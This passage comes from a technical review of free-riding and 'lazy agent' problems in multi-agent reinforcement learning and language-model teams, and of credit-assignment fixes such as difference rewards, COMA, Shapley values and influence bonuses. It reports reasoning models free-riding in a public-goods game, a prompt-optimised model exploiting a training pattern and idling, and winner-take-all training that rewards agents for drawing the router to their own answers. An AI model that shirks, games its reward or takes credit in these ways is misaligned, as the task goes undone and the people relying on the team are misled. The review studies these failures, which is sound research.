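then no equilibrium has a cost gap larger than δ. The constant C depends on the game and on how randomly the agents act. Halving the largest permitted gap thus takes four times as much risk aversion under this bound. The theorem says nothing about whether the remaining equilibria produce more reward.

In another class of games, risk aversion does raise the shared reward. Two robots push an object towards a target, and both lose reward if it misses. Risk-neutral robots each supply a third of the force needed, which is too little because each considers only its own loss from a miss, not the other's. More risk-averse robots push harder, and from the example's formulas, both do best when each supplies 40%. Beyond that, the extra effort reduces their reward by more than getting closer to the target adds.

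Qu and colleagues built the idea into PPO and compared the result with ordinary PPO run separately for each agent. In the new version, each agent trains against an adversary that takes its partner's place but must stay close to the partner's policy.

The closest test of the theory was a cooking game on a grid. Both agents received 1 when either picked up an onion and 10 when one went into the pot, while each lost 0.2 for its own movements and 2 for collisions. Ordinary PPO always produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and left its partner to cook. When Qu and colleagues paired agents from different training runs, sometimes both agents avoided moving, and the pair scored badly. With enough risk aversion, both agents contributed, their training reward was higher, and they did about as well with agents from other runs as with their training partners.

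In Tag, where two agents chase a runner, the risk-averse agents scored slightly lower in training but held up much better with new teammates and a new runner. Risk-averse agents also worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. Qu and colleagues then trained pairs of small language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. The share of problems both models answered correctly rose in all six pairings of different models, with the smallest gain from 0.605 to 0.622 and the largest from 0.711 to 0.848. The debate results concern robustness to a partner's mistakes. Only the cooking game penalized each agent for its effort, so it provides most of the evidence about private costs.

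### Language models that know their payoffs

A language model can also free-ride without any training on a team reward, because its prompt describes a game that rewards free-riding. In one public-goods experiment, researchers gave each model 20 tokens a round and let it choose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the n players. A contributed token returned only 1.6/n to its owner, so each player earned more by keeping its tokens, although the group earned most if everyone contributed everything.

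Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed about 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, an early *reasoning model* (trained to work through a problem at length before answering), contributed about 5.4. Across the reasoning models from the o1 and o3 series, contributions averaged around 40%, and some of their written explanations included the explicit claim that free-riding maximised their own payoff. Before each round, the models also chose whether to join a group whose members could punish or reward one another. Llama-3.3-70B joined up to 99% of the time and o1-mini 28%, so the difference in their contributions is partly due to the rules they chose.

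The researchers prompted models with private payoffs and didn't train them on a shared reward. The result shows that some models act on an incentive to free-ride once they recognise it, but not that shared-reward training produces free-riders. The models are also several generations old, and they differed in more than their capacity to reason.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested newer models directly against Holmström's incentive condition. A model could answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35. Alternatively, it could give up that reward and pay a cost k to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's task. A scripted partner made sure that uncovering the hazard led to team success and that answering the local question led to failure. Team success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a stated share α. Helping therefore paid the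 model only if

α > 0.35 + k

With k = 0.2 and an equal share of 0.5, a model loses 0.05 by helping, while the team as a whole gains 0.45.

Malenfant varied the share at nine levels of k and collected 3,015 decisions from each model. Three models switched from not helping to helping close to the predicted boundary. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which they helped when helping would lower their payoff by 0.05, leave it unchanged or raise it by 0.05.

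| Model | Loses 0.05 by helping | No difference | Gains 0.05 by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 68.9 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 14.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where it lost by helping, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both could identify the option with the higher reward every time when asked, so arithmetic mistakes don't explain why they helped at a loss. In their written reasons, they sometimes accepted the loss to keep the other agent safe.

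That willingness didn't carry over to every setting. In a fuller version of the game, without a scripted partner, Fable 5 uncovered the other agent's hazard 55.6% of the time when doing so had no private cost, 5.6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Both versions give the agent an incentive to free-ride, but a model's response depends on the situation as well as the payoff.

An agent may also make little effort because the task doesn't require it, which isn't free-riding. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite Muse Spark's prompt to raise the team's score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the model almost stopped paying to uncover hazards. In the training examples, the hazardous option was always the one that looked most valuable, so the model could use the new prompt to identify it without paying. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero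 when he reversed it, because uncovering hazards had become necessary again.

### Changing the payoff so that effort pays

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, redesigned the public-goods payoff for teams of language models. In their system, MAC-SPGG, models answer in turn, and each sees either the previous answer or all the earlier ones. An evaluator scores every answer, and the last one counts as the team's. Model i receives

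R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ/n) C − P · [C < B] + γ (c_i/B) C

The model's reward subtracts ℓ_i for its effort, such as the tokens it uses, and adds an equal share of a return ρ on the team's score C. It also subtracts a penalty P if the team misses the pass mark B. The last term, which is new, adds a bonus that rises with both the model's own score c_i and the team's score, with γ setting its size.

Liang and colleagues prove that this game has only one equilibrium in which every model plays sensibly at every turn, and in it every model contributes and the team passes. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, because the bonus depends on each model's own score, while in his setting only the agents' total output can be observed, and because the rewards here don't have to add up to what the team produces.

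The proof makes the strong assumption that ρ exceeds n times the highest marginal cost of quality. Each model receives ρ/n for every point the team gains, so this is already more than one extra point of quality costs it. With three models and a highest marginal cost of 0.2, for instance, ρ has to be above 0.6, and each model receives more than 0.2 per point. A model whose extra point adds a full point to the team's score would then have no reason to free-ride even without the bonus. The bonus matters more for earlier models, whose work affects the final answer only through the models after them. The theorem also requires the bonus and penalty to be sufficiently large.

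The proof also assumes that every score lies above some positive minimum, because a prompted model always writes something. The result that every model makes a positive contribution is therefore partly assumed. It further assumes that costs rise smoothly and increasingly steeply with quality, and that the models are rational players who choose how good their answers will be. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that language models aren't perfectly rational, and they use prompts and reinforcement learning to bring the models' behaviour closer to the equilibrium. The reinforcement learning adjusts a small policy that sets how each model generates its text.

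In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a chain of three copies of Qwen3-8B, each seeing only the previous answer, solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems with the mechanism and 77% without it. A mixed chain of Llama, SmolLM2 and Qwen models improved from 79% to 93%. A single Qwen3-8B reasoning step by step solved 89%, so both chains outperformed it only with the mechanism.

These figures measure accuracy, not effort, so it is hard to tell whether free-riding held the teams back. Ability clearly mattered too. On a general-knowledge test, the mixed team scored 78% answering in the order Llama, SmolLM2, Qwen, but 48% when SmolLM2, by far the smallest of the three, answered last.

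## How an agent stops contributing when every payoff is the same

A lazy agent gains no private advantage by doing less, but it can still stop contributing if its attempts to help lower the team's reward while it is learning, or if its work changes the reward too little for the algorithm to detect.

### When practice lowers the team's reward

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues described what they called the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), where they trained pairs of agents on a single team reward. In one design, a central learner that saw what both agents saw and chose both agents' actions learned inefficient behaviour, with one agent doing the work and the other doing little. A short version of the paper, *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* (2018), reports this outcome on several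 tasks.

They explain that one agent happens to learn something useful first. The other is still trying actions more or less at random, and some of these get in the first agent's way. This lowers the team's reward, so training discourages the second agent from experimenting. They give the example of two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. When the weaker player shoots, the result is usually worse than if the better player had taken the shot, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice needed to improve.

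Their Fetch task shows how this can happen. Two agents collect objects from the far side of a map and bring them back, and the team gets 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. On one map, a single narrow corridor connects the two sides. Suppose, using invented trip counts, that one agent makes ten trips in an episode when its partner stays out of the corridor, so the team scores 80. If the partner enters, the first agent makes eight trips and the partner makes one, so the score falls to 72. Two skilled agents who timed their trips well might make 15 in total and score 120. The algorithm compares the outcomes from training so far, 80 and 72, and moves the partner towards staying out. The partner would have to go through a long stretch of lower scores before the team reached 120, even though it would share fully in the improvement.

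Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven tasks, with ten training runs of 50,000 episodes each. Agents that each learned on their own from the team reward did poorly. Each saw only a few squares around itself, so it often received points for something its partner had done out of sight.

The remedy they proposed, *value decomposition*, gives each agent its own network, which estimates the value of that agent's actions from what it has observed. Training adds the estimates together and adjusts both networks until the sum predicts the team's return:

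Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the agents' observation histories and a₁ and a₂ are their actions. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value according to its own network. In Fetch, each agent's estimate came to follow its own pickups and deliveries, although the environment provided no information about which agent had earned the points.

Designs with value decomposition did much better overall but didn't always prevent laziness. On the one-corridor version of Fetch, Sunehag and colleagues still found a lazy agent when the two agents had separate networks. This can happen because the sum of the agents' values can predict the team's return accurately even if one agent earns all of it. The problem disappeared when the agents shared network weights, with a label identifying which agent the network was controlling. Whatever the active agent learns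 is then available to its partner, so the partner doesn't have to learn the task from scratch while getting in the way.

Sharing weights made another task, Checkers, harder to learn because the agents needed different behaviour. The team got ten times as much reward when one agent ate an apple as when the other did.

These experiments show that a pair of agents can settle into one-sided work under a common reward, but they are weaker evidence of why. The published results are mainly team scores, without a count of what each agent did, and no experiment varied how much the second agent's exploration disturbed the first. The paper's abstract also attributes laziness to a different cause, the agents' limited view of the map, and both causes could contribute.

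### When a teammate leaves little to add

An agent's effort can also matter less as its teammate improves. Suppose a team succeeds if at least one of two agents solves a task, and the agents succeed or fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The team's success rate is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

When the second agent's success rate rises, the team's therefore rises by only (1 − p₁) times that amount. The table shows this effect when the second agent improves from 0.2 to 0.5. The last column uses the two-standard-error rule from the earlier noise calculation.

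| Teammate's success rate | Team's rate before | Team's rate after | Gain | Episodes at each level needed to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 | About 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.03 | About 540 |

The second agent improves by the same amount in both rows. With the better teammate, however, the team's reward rises one-eighth as much, and detecting the improvement takes about 16 times as many episodes.

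A weak signal only slows an agent's learning, but a small amount of interference with its teammate can push it towards idleness. Suppose the second agent's attempts lower its teammate's success rate by 0.05. If the teammate's success rate is 0.9, trying is better than standing aside only if the second agent succeeds more than a third of the time. If the teammate's rate is 0.2, the second agent needs to succeed only about 6% of the time. An agent that starts with a success rate of 0.2 therefore learns to join in with a weak teammate and stand aside for a strong one. So if one of two identical agents learns slightly faster, the other can become permanently idle.

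The team may lose little on the training task, since a teammate at 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 to gain. The loss grows if the team later faces harder tasks or the idle agent gets a new partner. Testing each agent without its usual teammate would reveal this weakness, which can be missed when only team reward is measured.

### How team size changes the reward signal

As a team grows, useful work can become easier to learn at first and then harder. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied both effects in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, using populations where every agent learns from the average of its team's individual rewards.

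Their simplest example has two places. Visiting the first turns on a signal but earns nothing, and visiting the second earns a reward r if the signal is on. An agent alone gets nothing when it turns on the signal and has to learn that doing so leads to a reward later. With a teammate at the second place, it can get r/2 immediately. Radke and colleagues prove that in some environments like this, an agent on a larger team is more likely to receive a reward for such preparatory work.

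They also prove that as a team grows without limit, the average reward carries less and less information about what the team's members do. An agent that earns 1 more raises the average reward by 0.5 in a two-agent team, but by only 0.01 in a 100-agent team. Learning from the total reward instead wouldn't help, as the earlier noise calculation showed.

One experiment added two useless locations to the example and trained the agents with Q-learning for 50 trials of 1,000 episodes. An agent alone earned 25.2% of the best possible reward, and a team of two earned 66.5%. About a third of the agents' moves were random by design, so the pair did nearly as well as the set-up allowed. Larger teams fell further short of their own optimum. Their members learned similar values for every action, and spent too much time at the signal and too little collecting the reward. They had failed to learn which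 job each of them should do, rather than learning to avoid unpaid work as a free-rider would.

The result was similar in Clean Up. With four agents, two cleaned different stretches of the river while the other two picked apples. With six, three agents cleaned, but two of them mostly worked on the same stretch, which added few apples. Teams of two and four had the highest average reward. In Neural MMO, a larger game in which agents must collect both food and water, a lone agent earned nothing and teams of two to four did best.

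These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reward sharing, because each larger team also put more agents into the environment. Each of six agents may earn less than each of four simply because there aren't enough apples or useful work for all of them. Radke and colleagues also measured average reward, and a larger team with a lower average can still collect more in total.

### Difference rewards

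If an agent can't find its own contribution in the team's reward, a designer can try to calculate the contribution and train the agent on that instead. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the *difference reward* as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without the agent. A common version keeps the agent in place but replaces its action with a default one, such as standing still:

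D_i = R(s, a) − R(s, (a_−i, c_i))

R is the team's reward, s is the situation, a is the combination of actions the agents took, a_−i is the actions of every agent except i, and c_i is agent i's default action. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on what agent i did, so if one of agent i's actions gives a higher D_i than another, it also gives the team a higher reward.

The designer has to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This requires the exact reward function, a simulator that can return to the same situation and try the default action, or a learned model that predicts rewards. The choice of default action affects how much of the teammates' noise the subtraction removes. In a single step, it doesn't affect which of the agent's actions scores highest, because every score falls by the same amount.

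For one-step decisions, Castellini and colleagues' argument implies that difference rewards leave the average policy-gradient update unchanged. They can make a contribution easier to detect, but not larger. In the example where the teammate's success rate is 0.9, the difference reward is 1 only when the second agent succeeds and its teammate fails. Its average rises from 0.02 to 0.05 as the second agent improves, the same gain of 0.03 as before. Detecting the gain now takes about 300 episodes instead of 540, which is still far more than for an improvement beside a weak teammate.

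Difference rewards don't solve the problem in the Fetch corridor either. The beginner lowers the team's score from 80 to 72, so its contribution over the episode is −8 and it has an even clearer reason to stay out. It needs a way to practise without disrupting its partner's work, or shared weights that let it use what its partner has learned.

Help with a delayed effect is also hard to credit. Suppose an agent cleans the river and its teammate eats the resulting apples 50 steps later. If a designer calculates the difference separately at each step, the calculation for the later step compares the team's reward with what it would have earned had the cleaner stood still at that step. The apples would still have been there, so the difference is zero. The cleaning gets no credit when it happens either, because the teammate has not yet eaten the apples. To credit the cleaner, the calculation has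 to include the later effects of its cleaning.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method that includes those consequences. COMA trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the team's future return from the full situation and everyone's actions. It uses the critic only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

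For each action an agent takes, COMA compares the critic's estimate with an average over everything the agent could have done, while keeping its teammates' actions fixed:

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | h_i) Q(s, (a_−i, b))

Q is the critic's estimate, h_i is what agent i has observed so far, and π_i(b | h_i) is the probability that agent i chooses action b. The sum, called the *counterfactual baseline*, uses the agent's usual behaviour in place of a default action, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

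A critic with a separate output for every combination of actions would need a lot of computation, since five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations. Foerster and colleagues instead feed the teammates' actions into the network, which produces one estimate for each of the agent's own ten actions. They tested COMA in battles from the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit with a limited view. It performed significantly better on average than the other multi-agent actor-critic methods they tried.

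COMA's performance, however, depends on how accurate its critic is. Castellini and colleagues compared COMA with their own method, which applies the same kind of subtraction to the immediate reward rather than to an estimated future return. In a task where five or eight predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight, COMA did worse than agents that each learned directly from the team's reward. Its critic's predictions were less accurate than those of a network trained only to predict immediate rewards. But in another task, where agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks, the reward network predicted unfamiliar situations less accurately as the team grew, and performance fell below that of agents with access to the true reward function.

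Castellini and colleagues point out that COMA needs accurate estimates even for actions that agents rarely take. A lazy agent is a particularly difficult case because the critic has few examples of the agent working, so its estimate of what the agent could contribute is likely to be least reliable when the agent most needs it.

### Shapley values

Both difference rewards and COMA judge one agent against what its teammates actually did. If two agents do a job that either could have done alone, removing one of them changes nothing, so each gets a difference reward of zero. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit differently. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time, records how much each adds on joining and averages over every possible order:

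φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subgroup S that doesn't include agent i. Here |S| is the number of agents in S, n is the size of the full team, and v(S) is what S would earn by itself. In the redundant pair, the first agent to join adds the whole reward of 1 and the second adds nothing, so each agent gets a Shapley value of 0.5.

Credit for redundant work can be useful if it prevents both agents from giving up the job at once, but it can also keep an unnecessary worker busy. Suppose the team receives 1 for the job, minus 0.1 for each worker, so it gets 0.9 with one worker and 0.8 with two. The second worker's difference reward is −0.1, which correctly discourages it from working. Its Shapley value is 0.4, the average of 0.9 and −0.1. An agent trained on that value would keep working, because idling would give it zero.

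Shapley values also require far more information, because the designer must know or estimate what every subgroup would earn, including subgroups that have never worked together. Nine agents have 512 possible subgroups, counting the empty one, and 20 agents have more than a million. Averaging over a random sample of joining orders reduces the work but adds sampling error.

### Help that leaves no trace

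Calculating credit is especially hard when agents can't observe the help they give and receive. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key must then drop it for the other. It loses nothing by doing so, since it no longer needs the key. Malenfant and Richards call this a "hidden gift" because an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent has already used it.

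The agents' payoffs are not quite identical, since each keeps the reward for its own door. But an agent saves no effort and gains no reward by holding on to the key, so if it fails to drop the key, the incentive to free-ride cannot be the reason.

Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning methods, including COMA, value decomposition and two versions of PPO. After training with any of them, agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With value decomposition and three related methods, agents stopped dropping the key. Agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO with a shared critic, learned to open their own doors but almost never passed the key on. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their own door was open didn't solve the problem.

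When each agent also received a record of its own last action, plain policy-gradient agents learned to open both doors far more often than random agents, although their success varied a great deal. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX, an extension of value decomposition, still failed. Malenfant and Richards reason that an agent must be able to remember dropping the key before it can connect that action with the later reward. In the 2026 version of the paper, they tested longer records. Agents with their last eight actions did about as well as agents with only one, but success fell almost to zero when the eight were in random order, which supports the memory explanation. Two or four actions worked less well than one, which memory alone doesn't explain.

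The reasons the other methods failed are less certain. Malenfant and Richards suggest that a shared estimate of value mixes the experience of an agent that found the key with that of an agent that didn't. Agents also tend to drop the key before using it early in training and earn nothing, which makes dropping it look useless. COMA's loss became unstable during training. Malenfant and Richards don't fully explain why PPO failed, but they suspect that its limit on the size of each update may be involved.

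Some of these failures may have little to do with teamwork. When a single agent had to find a key and open one door, ordinary Q-learning never succeeded more than 50% of the time, even after an extensive search for better settings. Value decomposition and QMIX build on Q-learning, so they may have struggled with the basic task as well as with passing on the key.

Malenfant and Richards also varied the rewards of the successful policy-gradient agents:

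- With only the collective reward, which is the same for both agents, they still opened both doors sometimes, but much less often.
- With only the rewards for their own doors, they never learned to pass on the key.
- A bonus for dropping the key after using it led to success sooner.
- A penalty for continuing to hold the key after using it made them avoid the key altogether.

The penalty was meant to encourage sharing, but an agent could escape it by never starting the job.

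The most reliable results came from an extra term in the policy update that is meant to account for how the collective reward changes as the agents learn. A version that uses only the agent's own policy raised the success rate and made it steadier. To use it, the designer must know which part of the reward is collective and which is individual.

### Credit in Escape Room

In Escape Room, credit is easy to calculate because the rules specify the reward for every combination of actions. With one agent at the lever and one at the door, the team earns 9. If the lever agent had stood still, the door would have stayed shut and the team would have earned 0, so the lever agent's difference reward is 9. (The closed-door penalty in the 2020 rules raises it to 10.) If the door agent had stood still, the lever agent would still have lost 1 and nobody would have collected the 10, leaving the team with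 −1, so the door agent's difference reward is 10.

The table compares these figures with those for the other two methods. For the COMA row, we assume that the critic is accurate and that each agent has so far stood still half the time and played its part the other half.

| Method | Lever agent's credit | Door agent's credit | What the designer must know or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 9 | 10 | The team's reward with each agent's action replaced by a default |
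| COMA | 4.5 | 5 | The team's future return for every action each agent could have taken |
| Shapley value | 4 | 5 | The team's reward for every subgroup of agents |

All three methods give the lever agent a strong positive signal for pulling the lever, even though pulling lowers its own reward by 1. An agent that stood still because it couldn't detect its effect on the team's reward now has a clear incentive to pull.

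Better credit can bring an idle agent to the lever, but it is only a learning reward and doesn't change what each agent receives. The environment still gives −1 to the lever agent and 10 to the door agent, whichever method the designer uses. The designer could divide the reward according to the Shapley values, which add up to the team's total of 9, by taking 5 from the door agent and giving it to the lever agent. The two difference rewards wouldn't work as a division because they add up to 19.

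## Language-model teams trained on one reward

A team of language models can write thousands of words before anyone checks its answer. Often the only reward in training is a score for that answer, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then has to use that single number to make everything each agent wrote more or less likely in future.

### One advantage for every word

Many of these teams learn with *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that doesn't need a critic. The team attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others:

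A_g = (R_g − R̄) / σ

R_g is the reward for attempt g, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The simplest multi-agent version gives the attempt's advantage to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that any agent wrote during it. A blank reply in a successful attempt therefore gets a higher advantage than a careful plan in a failed one.

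This does not by itself encourage idling, because the eight advantages add up to zero. If an agent gives the same blank reply in all eight attempts, the updates roughly cancel, just as unearned reward cancels in any policy gradient. The blank reply becomes more likely only if it appears disproportionately in the successful attempts, by luck or because the agent's real replies tend to make the team less likely to succeed. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the team learns nothing from the problem.

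### A reasoner that stops reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a lazy agent in ReMA, a two-agent system. A *planner* breaks a mathematics problem into steps and decides when the work is finished, and a *reasoner* carries out the steps. The two take turns, and both are the same model with different instructions. Training uses a multi-turn form of GRPO that gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage.

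In one example, a trained team had to count the ways of arranging the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoner sent an empty reply, the planner marked the work as finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer instead of the correct 1,260. In a repaired version of the system, the planner sent the reasoner a question about which letters were repeated, and the reasoner identified both pairs and got the right answer.

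Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one message at a time and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect. During training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Instructions never to give trivial replies narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

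This method measures a message's influence on the next message rather than its usefulness, and a misleading message can have as much influence as a helpful one. A low score is easier to interpret because a message that changes nothing can't have helped much.

The team solved 75.0% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, before training and 74.4% afterwards. Its average over seven tests rose from 50.2% to 52.0%, so training improved the team overall while one member fell idle. But a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.1%, so the second agent brought no benefit.

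### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the algorithm. To stop long conversations from dominating an update, multi-turn GRPO divides each turn's push by the number of turns T in the conversation:

g_t = Z_t / T

Z_t is the push that turn t would otherwise give the model. Suppose two conversations begin the same way and earn the same reward, but one ends after two turns and the other after six. If Z_t is about the same size in both, the opening of the shorter conversation gets a push three times as large. Zhang and colleagues argue that training therefore favours whatever ends a conversation early. They found that conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average during the first 20 training steps.

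The formula supports only part of this argument. When both conversations fail, the formula penalises the shorter one three times as much, whereas Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises it less. The penalty is larger because dividing by a smaller number also increases the penalty for a failed attempt.

The two effects can cancel. Suppose a group contains four two-turn attempts and four six-turn attempts, and half of each kind succeed. Each success then has an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1. After division by the number of turns, the short attempts get two pushes of 1/2 and two of −1/2, and the long ones get two of 1/6 and two of −1/6, so neither length becomes more likely. If the long attempts succeed more often than the short ones, training moves the team towards long conversations despite the division.

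A bias remains if a conversation's length depends on whether it succeeds. Suppose the team takes two turns after a blank reply when it succeeds and six when it fails. If half of the attempts succeed, the average push is (1/2 − 1/6)/2 = 1/6 in favour of the blank reply, even though it doesn't help. Blank replies may well follow this pattern, because a planner that already has the right answer can stop at once. Zhang and colleagues report average conversation lengths, but these don't show whether the pattern occurs.

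### Repairing the planner and reasoner

Zhang and colleagues' repaired system, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing by the number of turns and adds a small bonus for messages that influence the next one. It averages the influence of similar messages from different attempts so that the bonus depends less on wording. It also lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it for doing so if ignoring the old work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

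The influence formula in the 2025 paper has its subtraction reversed. As written, it would reward messages for making the next message less likely. The surrounding explanation suggests this is a notation error. Both agents' measured influence also rose during training with the repair.

The table gives average scores, in per cent, on seven mathematics tests.

| Model size (parameters) | Team before training | ReMA | Single agent trained with GRPO | Dr. MAMR |
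|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

The repaired team, Dr. MAMR, beat both ReMA and the single agent at every model size, but reducing laziness may not explain the whole gain. ReMA's training was unstable, and its reward fell to zero after 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model. Dr. MAMR also learned to restart by training on prepared examples in which another model, GPT-4o, had inserted faulty reasoning.

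Changing one part of the system at a time gives some idea of what mattered. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the complete 7-billion-parameter system solved 52.3%. It solved 50.6% without restarts, 47.9% with the division by turns restored and 45.3% without the influence bonus. ReMA solved 42.6%. Removing the division by turns appears to help, but less than including the influence bonus.

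### Shared reward and winner-take-all

A message can influence the next one without improving the final answer. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) instead ask how much each agent changes the team's reward. In the teams they test, every agent answers the question, but only the answer picked by a program called a *router* earns a reward.

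If every agent learns from the reward for the answer the router picks, each agent moves, on average, in a direction that raises the team's reward. But randomness in its teammates' answers and in the router's choice also affects each agent's update.

*Winner-take-all* gives the reward only to the agent whose answer the router picked. This reduces the noise but changes what the agent learns to do. Write U_i for the expected reward that the team earns through agent i's answers. The team's expected reward J is the sum of these amounts, but winner-take-all trains agent i to raise only U_i. Ben-Gal and Tong show that the resulting bias in the gradient is

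∇_i U_i − ∇_i J = −∇_i Σ_{j≠i} U_j

The right-hand side measures the reward that agent i takes from its teammates by drawing the router towards its own answers. In the paper's example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected reward minus what the team would earn if the router could pick only agent 2.

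| Who is correct | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The winner-take-all payment is always the sum of the last two columns. When both agents are correct, agent 1 adds nothing but still gets 0.8. It could earn more by making the router more likely to pick its answer, which wouldn't help the team. The bias disappears if the router's choice doesn't depend on the answers' content, for example if it picks at random.

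### Measuring a contribution without adding noise

Ben-Gal and Tong also study signals that give each agent the shared reward minus a baseline that can't depend on that agent's own answer. One choice of baseline is the reward the team would have earned without the agent, which makes the signal a difference reward. All these signals have the same average gradient as the shared reward, so they can help only by reducing noise.

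The noise has three parts: one that no baseline can remove, one that depends on how far the chosen baseline is from the best possible one, and one that comes from errors in estimating the signal. These errors arise because the team never gets feedback on whether the answers the router rejected were correct.

A standard way to fill this gap is to predict whether each answer is correct, then adjust the prediction whenever the router picks that answer. Rarely picked answers get larger adjustments to make up for being checked less often. If the router picks an answer 1% of the time, the estimator multiplies the prediction error by 100 each time the router picks it.

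Ben-Gal and Tong tested this with three agents solving school mathematics problems. Each agent used the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model with its own small set of trainable weights. Early in training, the estimated contribution produced 1.9 times as much gradient noise as shared reward. The ratio rose to 15.4 later, when the router had become confident about which agent to pick. The exact contribution, which they calculated by checking every answer, would have produced 0.26 and 0.48 times as much noise as shared reward at these two stages.

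They then designed a hybrid signal that avoids dividing by these small probabilities. It scores an answer partly by how many other answers to the same problem agree with it. Its noise was 0.66 times that of shared reward early in training and 0.80 times later. But when they added GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the hybrid became 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward, so the improvement may not carry over to teams that use standard GRPO.

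Ben-Gal and Tong committed to 11 predictions about these measurements in advance, and nine held. One of the two failed predictions was about winner-take-all, whose bias the measurements couldn't distinguish from zero. In eight small simulated systems where they could calculate the gradient exactly, winner-take-all always ended below shared reward.

### Three agents and nine agents

With three agents, less noise did not produce the expected faster learning. Over seven runs of 500 updates, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid signal and 3.4 with the estimated contribution. All four of Ben-Gal and Tong's predictions about training failed, and in one run with the hybrid signal, an agent's performance collapsed. Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid in these teams, and this difference may have been too small to matter.

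Shared reward becomes noisier relative to a contribution estimate as the team grows. Ben-Gal and Tong compared the two for one of the agents' roles before any training, using an estimate based on agreement between answers. Shared reward was about 2.4 times as noisy as this estimate with three agents, 7 times with six and 11 times with nine.

The nine-agent test put three identical copies of an agent in the same team. The copies saw the same problems and rewards, but one learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the estimated contribution. Another three agents formed a second set of copies, and the remaining three didn't learn. The router picked answers at random, which kept the estimate's adjustments small and removed winner-take-all's bias.

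The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at five learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

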